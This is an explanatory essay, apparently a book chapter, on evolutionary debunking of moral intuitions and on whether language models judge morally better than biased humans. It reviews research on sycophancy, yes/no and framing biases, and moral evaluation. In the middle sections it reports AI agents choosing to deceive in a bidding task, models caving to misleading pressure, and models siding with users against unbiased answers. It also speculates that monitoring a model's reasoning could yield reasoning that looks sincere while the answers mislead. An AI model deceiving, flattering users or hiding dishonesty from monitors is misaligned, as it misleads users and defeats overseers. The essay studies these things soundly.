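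They claim only that a strong feeling isn't enough to justify parents favouring their own children, not that parents are wrong to do so. Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, suggest a justification. Children evolved to expect a parent's special love, and they might suffer or have trouble forming lasting bonds if their parents treated them like strangers. Nobody knows whether this would happen, but if it did, even someone who cared equally about all children would want parents to favour their own.

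Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that de Lazari-Radek and Singer don't apply their test consistently. The principle of equal concern tells us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't tell us what is good for anyone. Singer needs other beliefs for that, such as the belief that suffering is bad. These are among the easiest beliefs to explain by evolution, because a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation undermines partiality, it should also undermine the belief that suffering is bad, and then equal concern gives almost no guidance. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, but many parents would say the same about their duties to their children.

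They did briefly consider this problem, and replied that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being equally, it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't just go back to arguing about what makes him great.

In a reassessment of the original paper, also titled *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Roger Crisp (2025) finds another inconsistency. Selection should favour a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, rather than complete impartiality or pure egoism, the principle that a person has reason to pursue only her own good. So pure egoism passes the evolutionary test about as well as impartiality does.

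Crisp has nevertheless moved towards their view that equal concern is more secure than egoism, largely for reasons that don't depend on evolution. He imagines one planet where people sacrifice what is good without any reason, and another where they readily give up their own good for others. The people on the first planet seem less rational to him. Readers may disagree, but they can discuss his example without knowing how humans evolved.

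Vavova makes a similar point about an earlier argument from Singer and Joshua Greene. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save five. Greene and Singer suggest that we evolved an aversion to close-range violence. Vavova argues that if we already think there is no moral difference between pushing a person and pulling a lever, we have enough reason to doubt the intuition without the evolutionary explanation. Otherwise, the explanation would also cast doubt on impartial concern, which may itself have grown out of an evolved tendency to help.

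### Does the argument undermine itself?

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga extends the doubt to all beliefs. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he considers evolution combined with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God to guide evolution. Selection affects what animals do, and a false belief can lead to the same behaviour as a true one. He imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who would like a tiger to eat him. Whenever Paul sees a tiger, he thinks it is unlikely to eat him, so he runs away to look for one that is more likely to.

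If R means that human minds are reliable, N is naturalism and E is evolution, Plantinga's claim is that

P(R | N and E)

is either low or impossible to estimate. Someone who accepts N and E should therefore distrust all her beliefs, including N and E. Plantinga means this as an objection to naturalism, not to evolution.

The obvious reply is that false beliefs about predators get people killed. Paul survives only because his strange wish cancels out his false belief. That same belief may lead him to let his daughter walk past the tiger, even if he wants to keep her safe. A true belief about a tiger helps with almost any goal, but a false one helps only when another mistake or an odd desire happens to make up for it. Suppose Paul's false belief has an even chance of leading to a safe action in each of ten situations, independently of the others. His chance of surviving all ten is (½)¹⁰, about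 one in a thousand.

This reply works well for beliefs about tigers and fires, but less well for beliefs that our ancestors could get wrong without much harm to themselves, such as a flattering view of their own fairness. So evolution gives us reason to expect people to be better at judging where a tiger is than who deserves credit for a project. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend as directly on having true beliefs about the distant past, but scientists can test those beliefs with fossils and DNA.

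A second form of self-defeat concerns reasons for belief. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response to Street, which is that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. In Vavova's example, every tiger so far has eaten meat, which gives us a reason to think the next one will too. Selection can explain why people reason like this. But if the explanation discredits their reasoning, it also discredits their reasons for accepting the evidence for evolution, and the debunker can no longer appeal to that evidence.

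Trivers saw that his own theory raised a similar problem. A theory of self-deception, he wrote, "can always be turned back on the main theory itself". His example was the mistaken idea in biology that selection favours whatever is good for the species. Following the biologist Richard Alexander, he noted that we would expect such a theory to spread in a social species whose members want each other to serve the group.

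Critics could do the same to Trivers, since a theory that everyone hides selfish motives might appeal to a scholar who likes to seem tough-minded. That would be a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it wouldn't show that he was wrong. Researchers can test his predictions without relying on his sincerity, as Schwardmann and van der Weele did when they paid people in Munich for accurate estimates of their own performance.

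Someone who thinks evolution has made all human judgement untrustworthy can't use such tests, because people design them and interpret the results. She also can't rely on the evidence for evolution or self-deception, since that depends on human judgement too. Her view could still be true, but then no human could have good evidence for it, or for the belief that a machine would judge better.

### Distrusting judgements in one's own favour

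Vavova proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the more beliefs a debunking argument calls into question, the weaker it is likely to be, because fewer are left to support it. Her example of an argument that works starts from studies in which people judging otherwise identical CVs favoured candidates with typically white names over those with typically black ones. An employer who prefers Emily's CV to Lakisha's therefore has a reason to doubt her preference. She can recognise the problem because she can still rely on her belief that race is irrelevant to the job, and she doesn't need to know whether the bias evolved.

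The same kind of argument applies to the manager. Five of the 17 ideas she claimed in the earlier count were other people's, so when she remembers an idea as hers, she is wrong about 29% of the time. The evidence of her error comes from dated messages, not from the memories themselves, and no comparable record exists for morality as a whole.

She doesn't have to distrust the principle that people deserve credit for their ideas, and she needs it to see what was wrong with those five claims. Evolutionary theory can still help her choose which judgements to check first, namely those that would benefit her if others believed them and would do her little harm if they were wrong. People can reduce some of these biases with practice and outside checks, which would be impossible if all their judgements were equally corrupt.

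Self-interest can also affect which principles the manager accepts. She might decide that credit belongs to whoever wrote the report, and sincerely consider this a general rule. She could look for an earlier project in which she had the idea and someone else wrote it up, and see whether she accepted the rule then.

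## Do AI systems escape the biases that evolution gave people?

A large language model learns about morality from people, so it can pick up their biases even though it didn't evolve. This weakens step 5 of the argument, which implies that a model would judge the manager's question better than she does because it has nothing to gain from her promotion and natural selection never gave it a concern for its own status.

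### How a language model gets its moral views

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. If the model gave the word that really came next a probability p, its penalty is

−log p

Suppose a sentence begins "She took the credit for his idea, which was" and the writer's next word was "unfair". A model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word, so a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 and 10% gets 2.30. The penalty depends on what the writer wrote, not on whether the writer was right. If most writers excused bosses who take credit, the model would get lower penalties by predicting excuses.

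Pretraining alone gives a model something like moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over stories about violations of it and subtracted the average for other stories. Adding the resulting pattern to the model's activity shifted its answers to moral questions in a predictable direction. The patterns emerged in pretraining, and later training changed some of them.

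The second stage turns the text predictor into an assistant. People rate its answers, and developers train it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. The model's answers then reflect the tastes of the raters and the views of whoever wrote the principles.

A model has no genes to pass on, no relatives to favour and no body to protect, which removes some causes of human bias. But it can still repeat other people's biases, just as a clerk with no stake in a dispute can copy out a landlord's one-sided complaint about a tenant.

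In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that developers have overlooked the biases of the people whose preferences guide the second stage. Their commentary also describes biases with no obvious source in human text. In one study they cite, models developed prejudices about invented social groups, even though the researchers had controlled for the candidates' real quality.

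Models used as judges also tend to favour their own answers, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, this happens even when human readers consider the texts equally good. A model may just give higher marks to a familiar style, though the bias looks a little like people favouring their kin.

### Is training for approval like the pressure to be believed?

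In Trivers's theory, selection favours whatever makes other people believe a speaker, much as training an AI system on ratings favours whatever makes raters approve of its answers. Both reward the truth only when it helps to win that belief or approval. Suppose a user asks whether she treated a colleague fairly, and she didn't. If raters approve of 70% of the answers that tell her so and 80% of those that reassure her, training will make reassurance more common, even if nobody at the AI company wants that. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research suggesting that training on users' preferences produces it by default.

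The analogy doesn't extend to why a false belief is useful. Trivers thinks it helps a liar by removing the signs of stress from his face and voice, but a rater who reads text can't see or hear those signs. As in the earlier model of lying, self-deception helps only if it makes the liar less likely to get caught. If a system would write the same text with or without the accurate information, losing it brings no benefit. So training for approval favours pleasing answers, but it doesn't particularly favour systems that have lost the accurate information. The target of the flattery also differs, since Trivers's professors overrate themselves and a sycophantic model praises the user.

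*Evolving Deception* (2026) gives an example of deception without self-deception. AI agents competed in a bidding task and adapted their strategies over time. Even when the researchers steered them towards neither honesty nor deception, agents running on Google's Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns, and agents running on Qwen did so in 60%. The agents stated this choice in their recorded reflections, so the pressure to win hadn't led them to hide it there.

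Training could produce something closer to the self-deception Trivers described if developers also read a model's reasoning and penalised any sign of dishonesty. The highest scores might then go to a model whose reasoning looked sincere but whose answers still misled people.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

The best-known evidence of moral bias in language models comes from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The paper compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

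In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but mostly when altruism required no change. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates her job, which helps a lot of people. The models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

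The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when the manager asked whether she should name her colleague and when she asked whether she should leave him out. The researchers tested this on everyday disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people, and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models lean towards "no", whereas human survey respondents lean towards agreeing.

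Human evolution doesn't explain a bias that people barely show. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find its source. The chatbot version had both biases, but neither appeared in the version with only pretraining or in one trained further on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably came from training the model to behave as people thought a good chatbot should. A rater who never sees the model's answer to the opposite question may think a cautious "no" is responsible.

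Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The bias was still widespread, but it was a mixture of different biases. Some models leaned towards a particular word, some towards an option's position on the page, and some towards a particular verdict whatever its label. Several of the newest models looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels revealed a pull towards one verdict.

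These biases matter most in close cases. Huang models them with a logistic curve, which in simplified form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

In this formula, p is the probability that the model picks an option, θ is how strongly it favours that option on a separate graded scale, and m is the effect of the wording, positive for one wording and negative for the other. A small s means the model is decisive. Suppose s is 0.2 and m is 0.2 for one wording and −0.2 for the other. A model with no preference (θ = 0) picks the option 73% of the time with the first wording and 27% with the second. If θ is 1, it picks the option 99.8% and 98.2% of the time. A model could therefore do well on a test full of easy questions and still be unreliable about the manager's project if both people contributed to the idea.

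Longer reasoning helped only partly. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Huang had more success asking the models to state in their own words what they would do, then having other models classify the answers. The models committed to a choice 97.5% of the time. The classifying models, from two different families, agreed on 99.3% of the answers. The choices also mostly matched the graded scale (median correlation 0.87).

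### The same dispute told differently

The way someone tells a story can also change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 disputes from the same Reddit forum for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They used an AI model to rewrite the disputes without changing the basic conflict, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. They also varied how they asked for the verdict, using a smaller set of stories.

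| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

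When the models judged the same text three times, their verdicts varied on about 8.3% of the stories, and trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than that. The other changes had larger effects, especially where blame was unclear. When the researchers altered the story, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other person.

The last row is the most relevant to the manager, since people who want advice rarely give a model a list of verdicts to choose from. The models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when they had to give a verdict first, but 9.2% of the time when they got only the story, often offering sympathy and practical advice instead. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because free-form answers are hard to classify. Two people sorting them into five categories agreed on only 66% of them, though they agreed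 on 89% when they judged only whether the answer blamed the narrator at all.

Sycophancy doesn't explain all the results. In one story, a man questioned whether his girlfriend should drink Earl Grey, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the stories, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

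Models built to reason at length weren't much more consistent. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. The study didn't compare the models with people, who might also reach a different verdict when the person being judged is the one telling the story.

Free-form answers look trustworthy in Huang's results but evasive in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, probably because Huang asked for a decision while van Nuenen and Sachdeva supplied only a story. So the manager would probably do better to ask the model "Who should get the credit, and why?" than to describe the project and see how it responds.

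These results also cast doubt on studies that ask each question in only one way. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models match human moral judgement are unreliable.

### Pressure, pronouns and driverless cars

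A good adviser accepts corrections but resists misleading pressure. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave up 40.2% of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and 31.8% of their right answers under misleading pressure. On moral questions, the two rates were almost identical, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

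Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, but before any pressure, the models gave the "right" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the answer key, we would expect it to follow pressure towards the key and pressure away from it equally often.

The chance-level scores may also be due to the set-up. GPT-4o mini got 47.9% of the moral questions right. These came from ETHICS, a collection of scenarios with agreed verdicts. But *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) reports that the same model averaged 68.7% on statements about justice from that collection, so the test may have missed some of the model's moral knowledge. A more robust finding is that, among correct answers given with over 90% confidence, misleading pressure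 overturned 41.2% of the moral ones and 19.3% of the factual ones.

Fernandes and colleagues studied a different bias. They took 550 statements such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", wrote 27 versions of each, changing only who the statement was about, and asked nine models whether each version was fair. The models tended to favour non-binary people and disfavour men. The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, was 19.6% more likely to call a statement fair when it was about one non-binary person, and 22.9% more likely to call it unfair when it addressed a group of men as "you". Fernandes and colleagues suspect that both the training text and later training contributed, but their experiment can't separate the two.

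Some AI biases look like copies of human ones. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to rate blame for a crash in which either a human driver or an automated driving system killed a pedestrian. In an earlier experiment, 325 Chinese participants had blamed the machine and its manufacturer more than the human driver, at 7.92 out of 10 against 7.42. GPT-4 did the same, at 9.01 against 8.30. Its gap was 0.71 points, compared with 0.50 for people. In standard deviations, GPT-4's gap was nearly four times as large (0.99 against 0.27), mostly because its answers varied less.

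GPT-3.5 showed no such gap in that experiment, though the models, like people, blamed the machine more in a new scenario that was unlikely to be in the training text. The GPT answers about the first crash were collected in 2023, so current models may differ. Chu and colleagues also note that holding a new technology to a higher standard may be reasonable. But if this is a bias, it is against machines, so a system is more likely to have learned it from people than to have developed it to favour itself.

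### Do more capable models judge more like people?

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how wrong various acts were. One act was an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Compared with Americans in a 2015 survey, the models generally judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every AI developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on 116 scenarios and one group of human respondents.

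Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend in 75 model configurations. They chose whom a driverless car should save in unavoidable crashes, and Takemoto compared their preferences with those of people around the world. The distance D from human preferences shrank with the model's size S, roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79).

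The two findings can both be true. Takemoto included very small models, which may become more human-like simply by becoming more competent, while Kirgis compared mostly large ones. The crash scenarios also varied factors such as the victims' age and number, not loyalty to an employer. How closely models match people also depends on which people they are compared with. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

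A model that differs from the average person isn't necessarily wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, who distrust partiality because evolution explains it so easily, might welcome a model that gives loyalty less weight. But better reasoning may not be why Kirgis's models do so. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, which fits the idea that each company's training practices shaped its models' values.

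### Can a model detect its own bias?

Christian and Mazor tested whether models can work out what they would have decided without a piece of biasing information. They gave 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. Adding race and gender changed GPT-4.1's log-odds of a "yes" by 3.85 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. A fall from 99.99% to 99.5% is about that large, so many of the final answers may have stayed the same.

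The researchers then told the models to answer as they would have without knowing the person's race and gender. If the models could predict their own behaviour well, their answers should have moved closer to those they gave when these details were left out. Instead, the average distance grew from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen. On this test, the models were about as bad as people at imagining not knowing something they know.

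But a model, unlike a person, can consult a fresh copy of itself that hasn't seen the biasing details. Christian and Mazor let the models send such a copy the case without those details and read its answer. The models mostly accepted the answer, and their decisions became fairer and less sycophantic. Occasionally they overrode it and sided with the user, which Christian and Mazor call knowing bias because the model had seen the unbiased answer.

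The manager can't forget which of the two people she is, but she can give a model the messages about the project with neutral labels in place of the names, then swap the labels in a separate conversation. If the model credits the same label with the idea both times, instead of the same person, she should ignore its verdict. She still has to include all the messages, and she might leave out his email because she sincerely thinks it's irrelevant.

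Later training seems to change the prejudice that models express openly more than the prejudice they apply. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that such training greatly reduced models' openly expressed bias, while their implicit associations stayed about the same. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe models that spoke well of African Americans when asked directly, but were more likely to recommend convicting speakers of African American English. Yet Christian and Mazor's models, which were told the person's race, leaned in favour of Black people. The studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a test that names a group can miss a bias that appears when the group is only implied, or even show the opposite bias.

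A model's stated reasons aren't a reliable guide either. Kim and Flanigan's models abandoned 37.1% of their right moral answers under pressure, and 50.7% when asked to reason step by step. The researchers also classified 500 pieces of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. In 34.8% of the factual cases, the model had reached the right answer in its reasoning and then given the other one, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem. That happened in only 16.0% of the moral cases, while in 81.6% the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, so the model argued for the wrong answer. A user reading that argument would be in much the same position as someone listening to Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explain their choice of stockings.

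### Can training remove the biases?

Developers can retrain a model in weeks, while natural selection takes many generations to change a species. Marin-Llobet and colleagues think that removing all bias may be more feasible in machines than in evolved minds, though they don't expect any simple method to achieve it. But training may fix only the cases developers thought of.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that moral training can carry over from advising others to behaving well. At Anthropic, the researchers trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved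 the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits.

Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both reports can be true, since a few kinds of training may carry over even if most do not. But a model that stops misbehaving in fictional dilemmas may still answer "no" too often or judge whoever is telling the story too leniently. To find out, researchers would have to run tests like Huang's before and after the training.

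Developers also have to decide which biases to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many human shortcuts work well in most circumstances, and suggests judging each one by how it performs in practice. A bias towards inaction might be sensible in an AI that can delete a company's files. It is harder to think of a use for a bias that makes an AI contradict itself, telling the manager not to name her colleague and also not to leave him out.

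## How could anyone tell whether an AI's moral judgement is better than a human's?

When a model gives contradictory answers, we don't need a moral theory to know that at least one is wrong. A model that gives one clear answer is harder to assess. Suppose its answer is that the manager should name her colleague, and she disagrees. She may be biased, or the model may be wrong. If she agrees, she and the model may share a bias.

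This question poses a problem for step 5 of the argument. If self-deception makes human moral judgement untrustworthy, people's agreement or disagreement with an AI can't show whether it is more or less biased than they are. A thermometer can be checked in melting ice, which is at 0°C whatever anyone believes, but morality has no agreed equivalent. Researchers have instead assessed four things: whether an AI agrees with people, how people rate its answers, how well it identifies the considerations that matter, and how consistent it is.

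### Agreement with people

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that tests of models focus mainly on whether a model's judgements about carefully prepared scenarios match those of humans.

Suppose people answer 80% of some yes-or-no moral questions correctly. An AI that copied all their answers would agree with them 100% of the time, while an AI that was always right would agree with them only 80% of the time. If an AI is right with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to people's, the two agree at a rate of

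0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

so an AI exactly as accurate as people would agree with them 68% of the time. By this yardstick the copier comes first and the perfect judge second.

Very low agreement would still limit how accurate the AI could be. An AI that agreed with these people on 40% of the questions could be right on at most 60% of them, even if it was right every time they were wrong. But this calculation depends on knowing that the people are right 80% of the time, and someone who accepts step 4 can't assume that.

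Agreement between models and people can also depend on the exact wording of the test. When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios, the models' ratings resembled people's less closely (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*).

### The columnist and the chatbot

People can also rate moral advice without knowing who wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated answers by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates in this way, and generally gave GPT-4's higher ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that GPT-4's answers seemed better because of their style.

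Dillion, Mondal and colleagues used a harder comparison, with an expert ethicist, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). In their first study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by ordinary people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they found the model's explanations slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

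GPT-4o was OpenAI's newest model when the researchers first posted these results in 2024, but it is now several generations old. Newer models might well get higher ratings, but that wouldn't make the ratings better evidence of good moral judgement, because a model can win more approval by writing more persuasively without judging any better.

An older study, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), compared GPT-4 with Appiah on 20 of his columns. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers showed GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that its advice would match his style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. On average, they found GPT-4's advice as useful as Appiah's. The studies used different models and questions, so style may not explain why GPT-4o beat Appiah while GPT-4 only matched him.

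In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the whole method because a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. That is a good objection to calling GPT-4o the better ethicist, though it applies less to the Wharton panel of experts, who didn't prefer Appiah either.

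Blind ratings by strangers remove one source of bias. The manager might prefer whichever adviser lets her keep the credit, but a stranger gains nothing from her promotion. Strangers can still share a bias, and they will rate advice with that bias highly.

### Guessing who wrote it

Telling raters where an answer came from can distort their opinions in either direction. In two of the pilot studies for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who read that a breakthrough had made an AI more intelligent rated it as more moral. But people may mark an answer down because they think a machine wrote it.

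*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study involving Google DeepMind, examined this second possibility. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. An earlier version, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), describes the method. Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models answered 60 yes-or-no questions, with a short justification for each answer. The questions ranged from whether to wait for a sale before buying a computer to whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. Another 230 people then guessed whether each answer came from a human or an AI, earning a five-cent bonus for each correct guess. They also said whether they agreed with the answer.

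The raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. Accuracy fell below 60% when the researchers shortened the first model's answers and added typing errors. The raters had no overall preference for human answers, and they preferred the AI's in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right about the source.

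This may reflect prejudice against machines, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the disagreement may have come first. A rater who dislikes a cold calculation of lives saved may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show everyone the same answer and randomly label it as human or AI.

The preference for AI answers in hard dilemmas is also difficult to interpret, because the researchers averaged agreement with the verdict and with the justification. Raters may have liked the models' verdicts rather than their justifications. Being hard to tell from a person is also no evidence of being better than one, since a model that imitated the manager perfectly would copy her self-deception and remember the idea as hers.

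### Picking out what matters

A more direct test is whether an AI notices the facts that bear on a decision. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues had philosophers write criteria for good answers to 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether an answer identifies everyone affected. Models' answers averaged 85.1% for avoiding harmful advice, but 64.9% for following a logical process.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models just wrote an answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, lists by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria. The same models' ordinary answers had covered about 70%.

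I'm less sure than Zhu and Lazar of what this shows about moral reasoning. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2%. Perhaps even small models can identify most of what philosophers would mention. But the measure doesn't penalise irrelevant items, so a model might also score well by giving a long list of standard considerations that covers most dilemmas. I'd want to know how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher would cover.

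The models' lists also contained many considerations missing from the philosophers' lists. A large share of these were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people wouldn't count them as moral considerations.

Zhu and Lazar also thought that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. After AI models rewrote these to be more general, the average score for models' ordinary answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Part of this rise was to be expected, because more general criteria are easier to meet. No people wrote ordinary answers for comparison, so, as Zhu and Lazar say, nobody can tell whether the original scores were above or below human level.

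Written dilemmas also make moral judgement easier by supplying the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that highlight the morally important facts and never check whether a model can recognise that it needs more information. If the manager's account of the project leaves out her colleague's email, a good adviser would have to ask whether there was any written record.

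When Kilov and colleagues buried the important facts in irrelevant detail, models did worse relative to people. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, reports that such distractions hardly affected which facts models picked out in a later test of 1,000 cases. He warns that this test may have been too easy. Its cases also still stated the important facts somewhere in the text.

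### Competence or imitation?

A language model has seen far more old answers than any student, and it may give good moral answers by repeating them, just as a student who has memorised last year's answers can do well in an exam without understanding the subject. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. It distinguishes moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

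The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the proposals, explains them in UAB Reporter (2026). Testers should write new cases so that a model can't rely on memorised answers, and design them to mislead a model that is guessing what people want to hear. They should also repeat each case with different wording and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

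Testers should then change one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should therefore change when the party is added but not when Monday becomes Tuesday. If both changes alter the answer, or neither does, the model may have answered the original question correctly for the wrong reason.

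Moral standards also differ between cultures, a problem that Haas and colleagues think better questions can't solve. They suggest that countries may need to work together on tests suited to each culture. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

The reason an adviser is right matters when it meets an unfamiliar case. A model that has learned to name the person who sent the email will go wrong when the email merely forwards someone else's idea, whereas one that responds to who had the idea should still be right.

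Researchers should give people these tests too. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study might fail a test of whether their stated reasons were the real ones. If researchers apply the stricter standard only to AI, they can't conclude that people are more competent.

### Swapping who benefits

Changing details also lets us compare people and an AI without agreeing on the correct verdict. Lazar distinguishes three properties that such comparisons can measure. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question, robustness means giving the same answer when only something irrelevant changes, and coherence means giving answers to relevantly different questions that make sense together.

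For the manager's case, a tester could write one description of the project, including the email, and ask whether the report should name the colleague as the source of the idea. The judge would advise the manager in half the trials and the colleague in the other half. The facts stay the same, so a change of verdict suggests partiality towards whoever is asking. The tester could also vary which person the story mentions first, to check for a framing effect.

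Some verdicts will change by chance, so the tester needs to ask each version more than once, in separate conversations. Suppose an AI says "name him" with probability p when the colleague asks and q when the manager asks. The chance that one answer to each version will differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

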